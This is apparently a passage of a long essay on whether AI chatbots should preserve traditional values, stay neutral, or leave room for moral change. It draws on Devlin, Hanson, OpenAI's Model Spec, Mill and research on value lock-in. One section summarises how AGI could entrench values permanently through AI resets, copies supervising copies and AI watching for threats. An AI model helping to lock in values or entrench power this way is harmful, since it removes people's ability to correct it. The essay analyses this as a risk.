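Devlin, an English judge, made his argument in a 1959 lecture. He was responding to a government committee that had recommended legalising private homosexual acts between men. His main opponent was the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and Cuypers (2024), in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality*, reconstructs their dispute. Devlin's central claim is known as the disintegration thesis:

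1. A society needs shared moral beliefs in order to exist, just as it needs a government.
2. Breaches of the shared morality weaken belief in it, and because most people take their morality as a whole, doubt about one part spreads to the rest.
3. A society may use the law to protect whatever it needs in order to exist.
4. It may therefore use the law against immoral conduct, even when that conduct harms no particular person.

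Devlin qualified this by saying the law should tolerate as much individual freedom as it can, respect privacy where possible, and be slow to act, because strong feelings against a practice may fade. He also accepted that a society's morality can change, but he feared an "interregnum", his term for a period when people have given up the old morality and do not yet share a new one. The philosopher C. L. Ten discusses this fear in *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, on The Victorian Web. Devlin's fear of an interregnum is the part of his argument most relevant to AI, because the faster a morality changes, the less time people have to agree on a replacement.

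Hart pointed out that Devlin's thesis can mean two things. It might mean that a society is its shared morality. In that case even a small moral change would end one society and begin another, which is hard to believe. Or it might be a causal claim, which needs evidence, and Hart objected that Devlin had offered none. Ten adds that societies normally change one part of their morality at a time, while the other parts continue to hold people together. Devlin denied this because he thought the parts were connected, but he did not show that they were. The case Devlin was arguing about was the legalisation of private homosexual acts between men. Parliament legalised them in 1967 and British society did not collapse, though this is only one case.

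Hart also distinguished positive morality, the morality a group actually accepts, from critical morality, the principles people use to judge it. Both sides agreed that whether to enforce a norm is a question of critical morality. A government therefore cannot justify a rule for AI just by showing that most citizens hold the value it enforces.

Sincere fear of collapse does not justify enforcement either. Ten notes that such fear would equally excuse religious intolerance and racial persecution, and he puts the burden of proof on those who would take away other people's freedom. A defender of AI mandates can fairly answer that the burden should be lighter here, since a rule about what a company's product may say restricts people much less than prison. But such a rule still deprives users of information, as Pan and Xu's study of Chinese models found.

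Devlin's reputation has recovered somewhat. Feinberg (1987) thought that most readers would find the disintegration thesis indefensible, but that Devlin had a forceful point about existing law. English criminal law did not accept a victim's consent as a defence to murder, for instance, and Devlin took this as proof that the law already enforced a moral principle, the sanctity of life. Hart answered that such laws protect people from themselves. In *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, Lacey (2022) reports that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had clearly won, yet well over half the contributors to a 2013 anniversary issue on the debate preferred Devlin. Their preference is not evidence that moral change makes societies disintegrate, and that evidence is still missing.

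Some liberals accept a weaker version of the argument. Ten interprets John Stuart Mill as saying that every lasting society treats something as settled. People may, in this interpretation, question anything their society holds sacred, but they should not try to overturn all of it at once.

### What people already cherish

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. His argument does not require inherited norms to be wise or useful. People value some things as the particular things they are, and others because of the place those things have in their lives. More tentatively, Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given rather than try to reshape everything.

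His argument is about valuable things in general. Applied to ways of life, it runs as follows:

1. People reasonably value some things for themselves or for their personal connection to them, and not only for how much good they contain.
2. Someone who values a thing in this way has a reason to keep it, even if a replacement would be somewhat better.
3. Many people value their inherited ways of life like this, including how their family worships and marries.
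4. They therefore have a reason to keep those ways of life, even when better ones are available.

Cohen's bias differs from status quo bias, which favours an option just because it is already in place. His applies only to things that have value, so it does not protect a worthless or cruel custom just because the custom is old. A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* stresses that a large enough improvement can outweigh the bias.

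Other philosophers have tried to explain the same intuitions more simply. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions by their results can account for many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. An old village festival might then be worth more than a livelier new one because of its past, without any special bias in its favour. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that because people become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking an attachment is painful, there is a reason to favour an object someone is attached to over one that nobody is attached to. On either account the reason for preservation is real, but people can weigh it against other reasons.

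A government that wants to turn the argument into law will have more trouble with attachment, because attachments belong to particular people. The young woman's parents may cherish the custom of choosing a husband as a family, while she may have grown attached to her work and independence. Cohen's argument gives each of them a reason to preserve what they value, but it does not settle whose reason should prevail. It also protects whatever people cherish now, so in a community where most women choose their own husbands and value doing so, it would favour that norm over the older one. The argument therefore fits prevailing values better than traditional ones, and it supports official values only where people hold them.

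### Change without selection

The economist Robin Hanson worries about what he calls cultural drift, in which a culture's values change without anything testing whether the change is good for it. A farmer can try a new plough in one field and go back to the old one if it fails. A norm about marriage is much harder to test, because a whole community has to live under it for a generation or more. Hanson's argument has four steps:

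1. A culture's values stay workable only if cultures that adopt harmful values shrink, fail or copy more successful ones.
2. This check has weakened, because a great many separate peasant cultures have merged into national cultures and then largely into one world culture, and because wealth and peace let cultures survive their mistakes.
3. Values have meanwhile been changing faster, often because activists campaigned for the change and not because societies that adopted it did better.
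4. Many recent changes are therefore probably harmful, though the harm may take generations to appear.

In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that errors in copying culture may cancel out when many people each learn from different examples. They cancel less when everyone learns from the same few sources, such as a famous film or song. A handful of chatbots used around the world would be an even more central source than a film.

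Low birth rates are one of Hanson's main concerns. He expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually displace the present world culture. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* doubts this, because much could change in 50 to 100 years and a growing Amish population might adopt liberal values.

More generally, drift is hard to tell from improvement. Selection favours values that help a culture survive and multiply, and those values are not necessarily good. Hanson's post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's point that higher fertility or faster economic growth does not make a society morally superior. If women marry later because they can now study, births may fall while many lives improve, and this could count as decay on Hanson's measure. Drift and improvement would look alike to the people living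 through them, because in both cases an old norm loses support and most of those who adopt the new one consider it better.

One way to tell good value changes from bad ones would be to ask whether people changed their minds for good reasons. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has played a large part in past changes. If he is right, people should be less confident in their present values, but it does not follow that the older ones were better, especially since the conditions in which they worked may no longer exist.

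The argument also fits badly with a rule that protects prevailing values. If Hanson is right, today's values are the product of several centuries of drift, so locking them into AI would preserve the results of that drift. Someone who accepts both Hayek and Hanson should trust only norms that formed while selection was still strong, and few people's morality consists only of those.

### The argument from speed and scale

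These arguments concern moral change in general, and none of them singles out AI. The case for treating AI differently rests on how quickly and widely it could act:

1. A few companies decide how their chatbots answer questions about how to live, and hundreds of millions of people use those chatbots.
2. When a company retrains a model or revises its specification, the answers can change for all its users at about the same time.
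3. The effects of a changed norm on marriages, children and congregations take decades to appear.
4. The companies are not answerable to the communities that would live with those effects.
5. The companies could therefore change norms before anyone can find out whether the change does harm, and they should not be free to do so.

Preachers, novelists and campaigners have always changed norms too, but they usually had to win over one community at a time, while other people argued back and neighbours could watch the results before following. A chatbot could influence every community at once and leave none for comparison. That would remove the variety that Hayek's and Hanson's arguments depend on, and make Devlin's gap between an old morality and a new one more likely. Companies might cause this without intending to, if their chatbots showed a slight preference for independence over family duty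 in millions of conversations.

Experiments are needed to test whether chatbots can shift people's values this much. Some of the argument's other claims are too strong. Companies answer to customers, courts and regulators, though none of these represents a particular village or congregation. Models also don't all influence people in the same way. The reward models built on Gemma and Llama differed over relationships and achievement, so two sisters using different chatbots might get different advice. Even so, a few models offer far less variety of advice than the aunts, priests and friends people might otherwise ask.

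A law can also spread a mistake quickly. A ministry that sets the values for every chatbot in a country can change them all at once, and its views may change as fast as a company's. China's limit on births, for example, went from one child to three in about six years.

Some religious and conservative critics of today's chatbots reject building their own values into AI. In *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (Christian Daily International, July 2026), Dennis Petri, director of the International Institute for Religious Freedom, describes turning down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. Petri accepts part of the complaint behind the project, that models trained on mainstream text will seem biased to people who feel the mainstream has moved away from them. But Petri objects that a worldview a company can install with a written instruction is only "a costume",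 and that a chatbot built to agree with conservatives would confirm what they already think. Petri wants tools that help people discover when they are wrong, and says this used to be the work of education and of discipleship, the training of believers in their faith.

Petri worries about confirmation, which is almost the opposite of worrying that AI will change norms too fast. This is still a serious objection to a preservation mandate, and it comes from someone who shares many conservative views. Traditions have usually passed between people who know and correct each other. A chatbot that only repeats a tradition's conclusions might keep its wording in circulation while its practice declines.

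### What the arguments would justify

These writers offer little support for a legal duty to promote a list of values. If norms contain knowledge that nobody can fully state, a ministry cannot state it either, or check for it with a bank of test questions. Hayek mainly argued against the belief that people can deliberately redesign a society's morals. Officials who choose twelve or seventeen values and require every model to match them risk making the same mistake, even if they call the values traditional. Hanson warns that central powers strong enough to restrict competition between values would probably make the world's values converge sooner. He thinks many people who want such controls hope to lock in their current values.

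Devlin's argument is the only one that directly supports using the law, and his own limits would narrow any mandate. The mandate would have to follow the feelings of ordinary people instead of an official list of norms, leave room for those feelings to change, and intrude as little as possible on private conversations. A duty not to attack marriage would come closer to meeting these conditions than a duty to promote it. But Devlin gave too little evidence that attacks on marriage endanger society to justify even the narrower duty.

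The arguments give more support to a cautious default. Applied to chatbots, Chesterton's rule means that a chatbot should help someone understand what an inherited norm does before suggesting that they abandon it. The young woman could learn that her parents' role in the match may bring help with children, money in hard times and relatives who will step in if the marriage goes badly. She could also learn how the custom harms women who do not want it. The choice would then be hers, as it was Joan of Arc's. The chatbot would not have to take the parents' side, and a user who had already thought the matter through could tell it to skip the explanation.

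A bar on AI-led change has the broadest support. It would forbid companies from using chatbots to move people away from their norms, but leave citizens free to argue, campaign and convert each other. Burke, Devlin, Cohen and Hanson all give reasons for it, and the argument from speed and scale supports singling out AI. That argument applies equally to a company trying to revive an older morality by the same means, because a sudden revival would be just as hard to observe in time.

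This bar resembles the neutrality view's duty not to steer users, but the two can lead to different answers. Suppose the young woman never asks what her parents' custom is for. Someone who accepts Chesterton's rule would want the chatbot to raise the subject anyway. A strict neutralist might call that steering, unless the chatbot also raised the case for leaving.

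## The case for neutrality between values

Under the neutrality view, a chatbot would not nudge people away from inherited norms or back towards them. OpenAI's Model Spec shows how a developer can turn this view into instructions for a model.

### Three rules in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes the rule "Don't have an agenda", under which a model must never steer a user to pursue its own agenda. The rule allows persuasion that the user asks for. If someone writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, the model should argue for taxes. The first draft was stricter. Its defaults, listed in *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024), included "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

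Under a second rule, "Assume an objective point of view", a model should follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Where views compete, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each view and how much evidence supports it.

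One of the rule's examples is about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value the jirga and mentions that some of its rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds. An answer fails if it adds that modern courts should probably replace the jirga.

Under the third rule, "No topic is off limits", a model should never avoid a subject only because it is sensitive or controversial. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". If a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre, along with China's censorship of them. An answer that covers only the square's parades and monuments breaks the rule. A model trained to refuse questions as China's standard requires would probably break the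 rule too.

### Who can override the rules

The Spec gives most of its rules a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. Users and developers can override a user-level rule, but only with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

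| Rule | Level in the October 2025 text | What users and developers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Don't have an agenda | None of its own, but a root-level rule bars models from pursuing other goals | They can ask for one-sided content, but cannot give the model free rein to pursue its own aims |
| Assume an objective point of view | User | They can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint |
| No topic is off limits | Guideline | They can narrow the subjects, even implicitly |

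Neutrality is mostly a default that developers can override. A developer can tell an OpenAI model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should then argue that side even when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A church could build an openly Catholic chatbot. A company could also build one with a hidden slant, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

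OpenAI makes firmer promises about its own products, such as ChatGPT. It says that customising or localising them should never override a rule above guideline level, except to comply with the law. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it also promises never to use its own standing instructions to compromise objectivity intentionally. But the rule on open topics is only a guideline, so the first promise does not protect it. The legal exception also means that a country that required chatbots to uphold traditional values could make ChatGPT less neutral within its borders, though OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes of this kind.

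Because the model needs an explicit instruction, the young woman deciding between a marriage and a job abroad would have to ask it to answer as a devout adviser would. It should not quietly start doing so, even if her earlier conversations suggest that she is devout. OpenAI wants such shifts to be explicit so that users can see them.

### The 2026 revisions

The update of 18 August 2026 gave new guidance on teenagers and changed how models should handle false premises in users' questions and describe their own abilities, but OpenAI mentions no change to these three rules. A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this revision reorganised the document around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

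The October revision also adjusted some defaults. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default on following relevant social norms, which could conflict with neutrality. A model that applied this default to its advice might favour whatever the user's community expects. But the article mentions social norms alongside professional ones, as part of doing careful and reliable work, so the default may concern only the model's own conduct.

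In tests by Guo and Wolfe, models' compliance with the whole Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

### OpenAI's reasons

The Spec's main reason for the rule against agendas is that "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". If a chatbot leads someone to a conclusion by hiding the other side, that person has not fully made up their own mind, even if the conclusion is right.

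Another reason concerns the developer's authority. OpenAI argues that if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For the same reason, the company treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want models to pursue it independently. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the October 2026 text also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

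The Spec also argues that an AI avoiding a topic across a very large number of conversations could shut some viewpoints out of public life. This is close to the conservative worry about a few companies changing everyone's norms at once, and it gives traditionalists a reason to support neutrality.

The argument about authority has the widest appeal, because people can accept it without putting much value on autonomy. A devout father may not think his daughter should decide alone whom to marry, but he can agree that a software company has no right to decide for her.

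### From the liberal state to the chatbot

Political philosophers have long made a similar argument about governments. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls observed that free people who reason in good faith still arrive at different religions and philosophies. He argued that a state that imposed one of these would be using power that belongs to all its citizens on behalf of only some. He concluded that a state should justify its basic laws by principles that people with different reasonable outlooks could each accept, and should not set out to promote any one outlook.

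*The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a commentary for Lawfare, finds the same idea in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. According to the commentary, the constitution prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, so Claude should present balanced perspectives and not advocate. Rozenshtein, a law professor on leave who now works at Anthropic, calls this a recognisably Rawlsian liberalism. The commentary also reports that Anthropic admits its framework is not fully neutral between ethical positions.

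Rawls's argument does not automatically apply to companies. He was concerned with state power, which people cannot escape and which can imprison them, and he did not ask churches or newspapers to be neutral. Whether his argument applies to chatbots depends on how hard they are to avoid. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology, like basic internet infrastructure. If it does, and only a few companies supply it, people would find it difficult to escape a slant in those companies' models. But if people could easily choose between many chatbots with openly different outlooks, that variety could protect them about as well as making every chatbot neutral.

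Rawls's argument applies more directly to governments that write values into AI. China and Russia use state power to favour official lists of values, which is close to what he ruled out. Their governments could reply that they never accepted his view of the state, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already hold a liberal view of the state.

### Neutrality of intent and neutrality of effect

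A system has neutrality of intent if its designers do not aim to favour one way of life over another. It has neutrality of effect if it leaves every way of life with as much support as it would have had otherwise. Rawls accepted a version of the first, which he called neutrality of aim, but thought the second impossible because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to sustain than others. For example, the freedom to leave a religion is harder on faiths that rely on social pressure to keep their members.

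A chatbot would face the same problem. Suppose thousands of women ask whether to accept the husbands their parents favour, and each receives a balanced answer. If most of them already know the case for accepting but have never heard the case for refusing, the answers will probably lead more women to refuse than to accept. The chatbot's effect would then not be neutral, even if its developer intended it to be. To cancel the effect, the developer would have to steer users by hiding or playing down the arguments for refusing.

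The Spec aims at neutrality of intent by telling a model to support users' explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". Neutral intent is achievable, and outsiders can partly check for it by reading a developer's instructions. But it is too low a standard on its own, because a model can acquire a slant that nobody intended, as the reward models built on Gemma and Llama did.

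A more useful standard is whether a model's answers treat different views evenly. A tester could ask the model for the best case for accepting the marriage and the best case for refusing it, then compare their quality. The tester would not need to know what the developer intended or predict what users will decide. Audits of chatbots' answers take roughly this approach.

### The American order on federal purchases

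President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires them to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

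The word "intentionally" limits this rule to deliberate acts. The order also lets companies meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specification, test results or similar documents. A published specification can therefore help a company sell to the government.

The order's wording is one-sided. It presents diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideological dogma and names ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, but gives no comparable example from the political right. Its defenders can point to real failures, including an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, and add that the principle as written also covers a conservative slant. But a company that depends on federal contracts has more reason to remove the slant the order names than the opposite one. A demand for neutrality can therefore push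 models in one direction if the buyer decides what counts as a departure from it.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued guidance for carrying out the order in December 2025. The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It called for documentation from suppliers, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, and contract terms that require compliance. Under the order, a supplier that loses a contract for breaking the terms may have to pay the cost of taking its model out of service. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and does not regulate the chatbots that companies offer the public.

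### Which questions are closed

The Spec is neutral on only some questions. The rule that keeps a model from taking a stance on euthanasia also requires it to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI wants straightforward answers wherever there is no moral ambiguity, so it has to decide which questions are unambiguous. Critics can fairly object that deciding this is a way of judging morality.

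The examples OpenAI chooses can also change. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* described an earlier version of the rulebook in which the approved answer to "Do Black lives matter?" was an unequivocal yes. The October 2025 objectivity section omits that example. Readers can no longer tell from the examples how a model should treat the question, though the removal doesn't show that OpenAI now considers it open.

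Supporters of neutrality can answer that the exceptions follow from the view itself. Rawls's neutrality extends only to reasonable outlooks, those willing to treat other people as free and equal. Slavery denies some people the right to run their own lives, so nobody can defend it by appealing to that right. Developers can also take their list of closed questions from existing human rights treaties and declarations.

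This is a good answer for slavery and genocide, but human rights documents also cover family and religion. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage and protects the freedom to change one's religion. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the declaration in 1948, partly because of these provisions. A chatbot that followed the declaration would tell the young woman that nobody may force her to marry, but it could stay neutral on whether she should accept a match she is free to refuse.

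That limit is sensible, but someone has to set it. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Spec, a group from several departments approves them, and the company considers public feedback. A neutral developer settles far fewer moral questions for its users, but it still has to justify settling the ones it does.

### Giving more space to accepted views

The instruction to divide attention according to acceptance and evidence works reasonably well for factual disputes, where broad agreement among experts is often a sign of good evidence, but it is harder to defend for moral disputes. If 90% of people accepted a custom and a model divided a 600-word answer strictly by acceptance, the critics would get 60 words. Abolitionists would have got no more than that in a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery. The Spec now exempts slavery, but no such exemption can be written for a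 wrong that most people do not yet recognise.

The Spec also does not define whose acceptance counts. A view of marriage could be common in the user's village, rare in her country and common worldwide. If a model judged acceptance by opinion in the user's own society, the instruction would come close to the Chinese standard's "mainstream perception".

Another example in the Spec shows how easily a default can favour common practice. When a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, the approved answer begins "Absolutely!", and an answer that turns to the country's unfinished work on equality fails. The user wants reassurance, so an unrequested lecture would be tiresome. The approved answer mentions that people celebrate in their own ways, but it still endorses an accepted custom and leaves out its critics.

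A supporter of neutrality could reply that the alternatives are worse. Equal space for every view would give a fringe theory as much room as a major religion. A developer that gave extra space to the minority views it found promising would be trying to lead public opinion. The Spec also reduces the problem, because a model should give each significant view its strongest arguments and should generally argue for any position on request. Even a 60-word case can be strong, and the user can ask for more.

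But users can only ask for more about a view they have heard of. A better rule for moral questions would separate a view's popularity from the space it gets, which the Spec combines. A model could report how many people hold each view, since that is a fact, while giving each serious view enough space to make its reasons clear. The developer would still have to decide which views were serious.

### Traditions that do not offer a list of options

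Even a perfectly balanced list presents a religious duty as one option among several, and the reader as the one who chooses. In some traditions, a believer with a question about marriage goes to a scholar or an elder for a ruling. Rozenshtein notes that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony ahead of individual autonomy.

The Spec leans towards the individual in other places too. It tells models to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for "self-actualization", along with kindness, truth and human flourishing. Many people want to realise their potential, but someone who believes a good life consists of fulfilling duties to parents and God might not describe their aims that way.

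Liberals usually answer that a list of arguments doesn't require anyone to decide for themselves how to live. The young woman can read the arguments and then do as her parents wish. She can also ask the chatbot to answer from within her religion, or use a service her religious community has built on the same model. Because the Spec allows all this, its neutrality can accommodate traditions that aren't neutral. A law requiring every chatbot to give balanced lists couldn't accommodate them, because it would stop the community's own service from taking the community's side.

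The default still matters because many people never change it. A user who does not say what kind of answer she wants gets the list. The model could reduce this problem by asking whether she wants to know what her tradition teaches, hear a range of views, or talk through how her family would react to each choice. Her parents might object that even this question leaves the decision to her, but no answer to a private message could avoid that entirely.

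## The case for leaving room for moral change

The neutrality view mostly concerns how a chatbot affects one user in one conversation. Supporters of the openness view are more worried that, over decades, AI could make a whole society's present values harder to criticise. They argue first that some of those values are probably wrong.

### Mill on fallibility

John Stuart Mill made this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he wrote, meaning that people who suppress an opinion treat their certainty as a guarantee of truth. Mill thought whole ages make mistakes, just as individuals do. His most troubling example was Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and philosopher. Mill considered him the most enlightened ruler of his time, but Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he believed their faith would make Roman society fall apart,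 a fear much like Devlin's.

If Mill is right about Marcus Aurelius, a wise and well-meaning emperor who persecuted Christians, neither intelligence nor good intentions protect people from moral error. Many thoughtful people once confidently accepted slavery, and the present generation has no obvious reason to think it is the first to avoid such errors. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that a society can go wrong in many separate ways, such as being mistaken about who matters, what harms them or who owes them help. If a society had a 90% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions, it would have only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

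Nobody can tell in advance which beliefs are mistaken, so Mill wanted to protect criticism of all beliefs, including those nearly everyone holds.

One objection is that governments and companies have to act on some values before they can be certain of them. Mill agreed, but he distinguished between presuming a belief true because it has survived open challenge and assuming it true in order to forbid the challenge. A developer can therefore choose a default position for its chatbot without claiming to be infallible. It comes closer to the attitude Mill criticised if it trains the chatbot never to state the case against that position. Mill also anticipated the argument that some beliefs need protection because society depends on them. He answered that this dependence is itself open to dispute, so officials who protect a belief for that reason are claiming to be infallible about whether society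 needs it.

The argument has two limits when applied to AI. First, Mill was defending people's freedom to speak, and a chatbot that refuses to make an argument does not silence people who can make it elsewhere. How much such refusals matter depends on how much people come to rely on chatbots. Second, new values can be wrong just as old ones can, so the argument protects traditionalists from a reforming company as much as it protects reformers from a conservative ministry.

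### How AI could fix values in place

Mistaken values have so far always had a chance to change, if only because the people who enforced them died. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of Egyptian gods other than Aten, but the traditional religion gradually returned after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove this safeguard. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. This depends on four assumptions:

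1. **The institution can store its values without loss.** Computers can keep several copies of the same data and go by the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. The institution could also store whole minds. Nobody can ask the Bible's authors about a dilemma raised by a new technology, but a stored AI could answer such questions.
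2. **People can build AI that pursues those values.** Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. But the institution would need only human-level AI whose values were close enough to its own, and it could afford slow and expensive methods because it would have no rivals to keep up with.
3. **The values do not drift as the AI learns.** The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state, have unchanged copies supervise the experienced ones, and put hard questions to many copies that had heard the evidence in different orders.
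4. **Nobody can overthrow the institution.** It would need overwhelming military and economic power, with loyal AI systems doing every essential job and watching for threats.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the assumptions about storage and overthrow solid, but they are less certain about those on building loyal AI and keeping it loyal. They are most confident about stability over millions of years, because a society willing to give up economic growth and new technology could avoid most situations that might change its values. They claim only that lock-in is feasible and leave open whether anyone will want it.

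If an argument kept unsettling the AI's values, a sufficiently fearful institution could ban philosophical inquiry altogether. Even incoherent values could then last, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence through the open discussion that Mill relied on to correct error.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a long life does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change, and software decays even though people can copy it perfectly. This is a good objection to the idea that AI would keep values fixed just by being immortal, but it is weaker against Finnveden and colleagues. They rely on active measures such as supervision and resets, and human organisations cannot reset their staff to an earlier state of mind.

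The assumption about power seems to me the hardest to meet, since the world's major states would have to agree on such an institution or one of them would have to defeat the rest. But such an institution could develop gradually. A government might at first want only enough stability to survive a few decades of rapid change, and then find each extension easier than the last.

### Plural values and a long reflection

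William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that if values may one day become fixed, people should first make as much moral progress as they can. Moral progress means improvement in moral belief or practice.

MacAskill therefore wants the world to keep many different values. If everyone converged on one set, there would be little pressure to change it and nothing to compare it with. He favours political experiments, cultural diversity and free speech, and even suggests international limits on how populous any one country may become, much as competition law limits how far one company can dominate a market. His ideal is a "long reflection", in which a world safe from catastrophe debates what a good life is. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as locking in values or settling other star systems.

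The proposal faces what MacAskill himself calls the lock-in paradox, because preventing a more complete lock-in requires locking in some institutions and ideas. As Hanson warned, a central power strong enough to protect the long reflection might fix its own values instead. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection. Many constitutions already try to do this by making elections and free speech hard to abolish while leaving most other questions to ordinary politics. Constitutions sometimes fail, and if a world institution failed, there might be no outside power to correct it.

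A long reflection isn't neutral either. MacAskill believes moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion. Someone who believes God has already revealed how people should marry may see centuries of open debate as a way of gradually weakening that belief. MacAskill can answer that believers would remain free to argue for their view throughout, which a rival faith in control of a locked-in world might not allow. That gives believers a strong reason to accept a long reflection, though they may still see it as a compromise.

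### Machines that follow the consensus

Even without AGI or a world government, values could also become harder to change. Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argued in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that the ordinary way of building ethical machines could have this effect. Their argument covers any system that uses a representation of human values to act or to advise people. That includes a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit, but not a fire alarm.

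Engineers usually look for values that everyone shares, such as human rights, but these are too general to settle most decisions. People tend to prefer machines whose moral judgments match their own, so companies have a commercial reason to use their customers' values for the rest. The machines therefore come to reflect what most people already think.

Kenward and Sinclair then argue from several psychological premises that such machines would hold those values in place. People hand moral decisions to authorities they trust, as when non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them. When an automatic system usually seems right, people become less willing and able to question it, which is how over-reliance on autopilots has caused accidents. People also tend to rationalise the rules they live under, which helps outdated rules survive. English employment law, for example, still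 contains rules designed for masters and servants.

Another premise is that people do not always live by the values they profess. Someone who claims to care about the climate but flies often may feel uncomfortable about it. A machine whose advice reflects how most people behave can relieve that discomfort by confirming that flying often is normal. Finally, moral change has usually come from minorities who won others over by argument, example and self-sacrifice. People who let a machine decide for them are less exposed to such minorities.

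Some evidence supports each premise, but it comes from rabbis, autopilots and courts. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledged that few machines were making moral decisions in 2021, so little direct evidence existed. Today's chatbots also differ from the machines they described, because a chatbot can not only state a verdict but also explain a minority's reasons. It may be the first to present those reasons to someone whose family and neighbours all agree with each other. Experiments and usage data are therefore needed to show whether AI entrenches beliefs in practice.

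Kenward and Sinclair reject the remedy of building more progressive values into AI systems. Engineers would have to choose among possible improvements according to their own outlook, without the degree of democratic support they can claim when they encode prevailing values. The remedy could also backfire, because people often resent those who seem to claim the moral high ground and often discount the opinions of outsiders, and they may see a machine as both. Kenward and Sinclair's view that machines can offer only the least effective kinds of persuasion, such as sensible reasons, is now less convincing, because later experiments found that conversations with AI can durably weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories.

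### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different remedy, progress alignment, which would train a model on how values have changed instead of giving it today's values or an engineer's idea of better ones.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws, newspapers and speeches. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's writing. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time. To measure a model's values, the researchers used questions from a bank of 5,104 and condensed the answers into 19 numbers, covering matters such as loyalty, fairness and willingness to deceive. They then measured how closely two models' numbers matched, with 1 as a perfect match.

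The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts without seeing everything about its situation. Here, the agent cannot observe people's values. In each round, which represents a century, the AI asks people questions or makes requests of them, observes their replies and updates itself. The people's values then change, and a scoring rule rates the outcome. Unlike most methods of training AI on human preferences, this model does not treat those preferences as fixed.

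Qiu and colleagues set three tasks within this framework:

| Task | What the AI has to do | What earns a high score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Keep up with people's values as they change | Matching the values of the current century | 7.03 out of 8 |
| Predict | Anticipate where values are heading | Matching the values of later centuries | 31.68 out of 45 |
| Co-evolve | Learn from people while also influencing them | Moving people towards the values of later centuries | 38.96 out of 45 |

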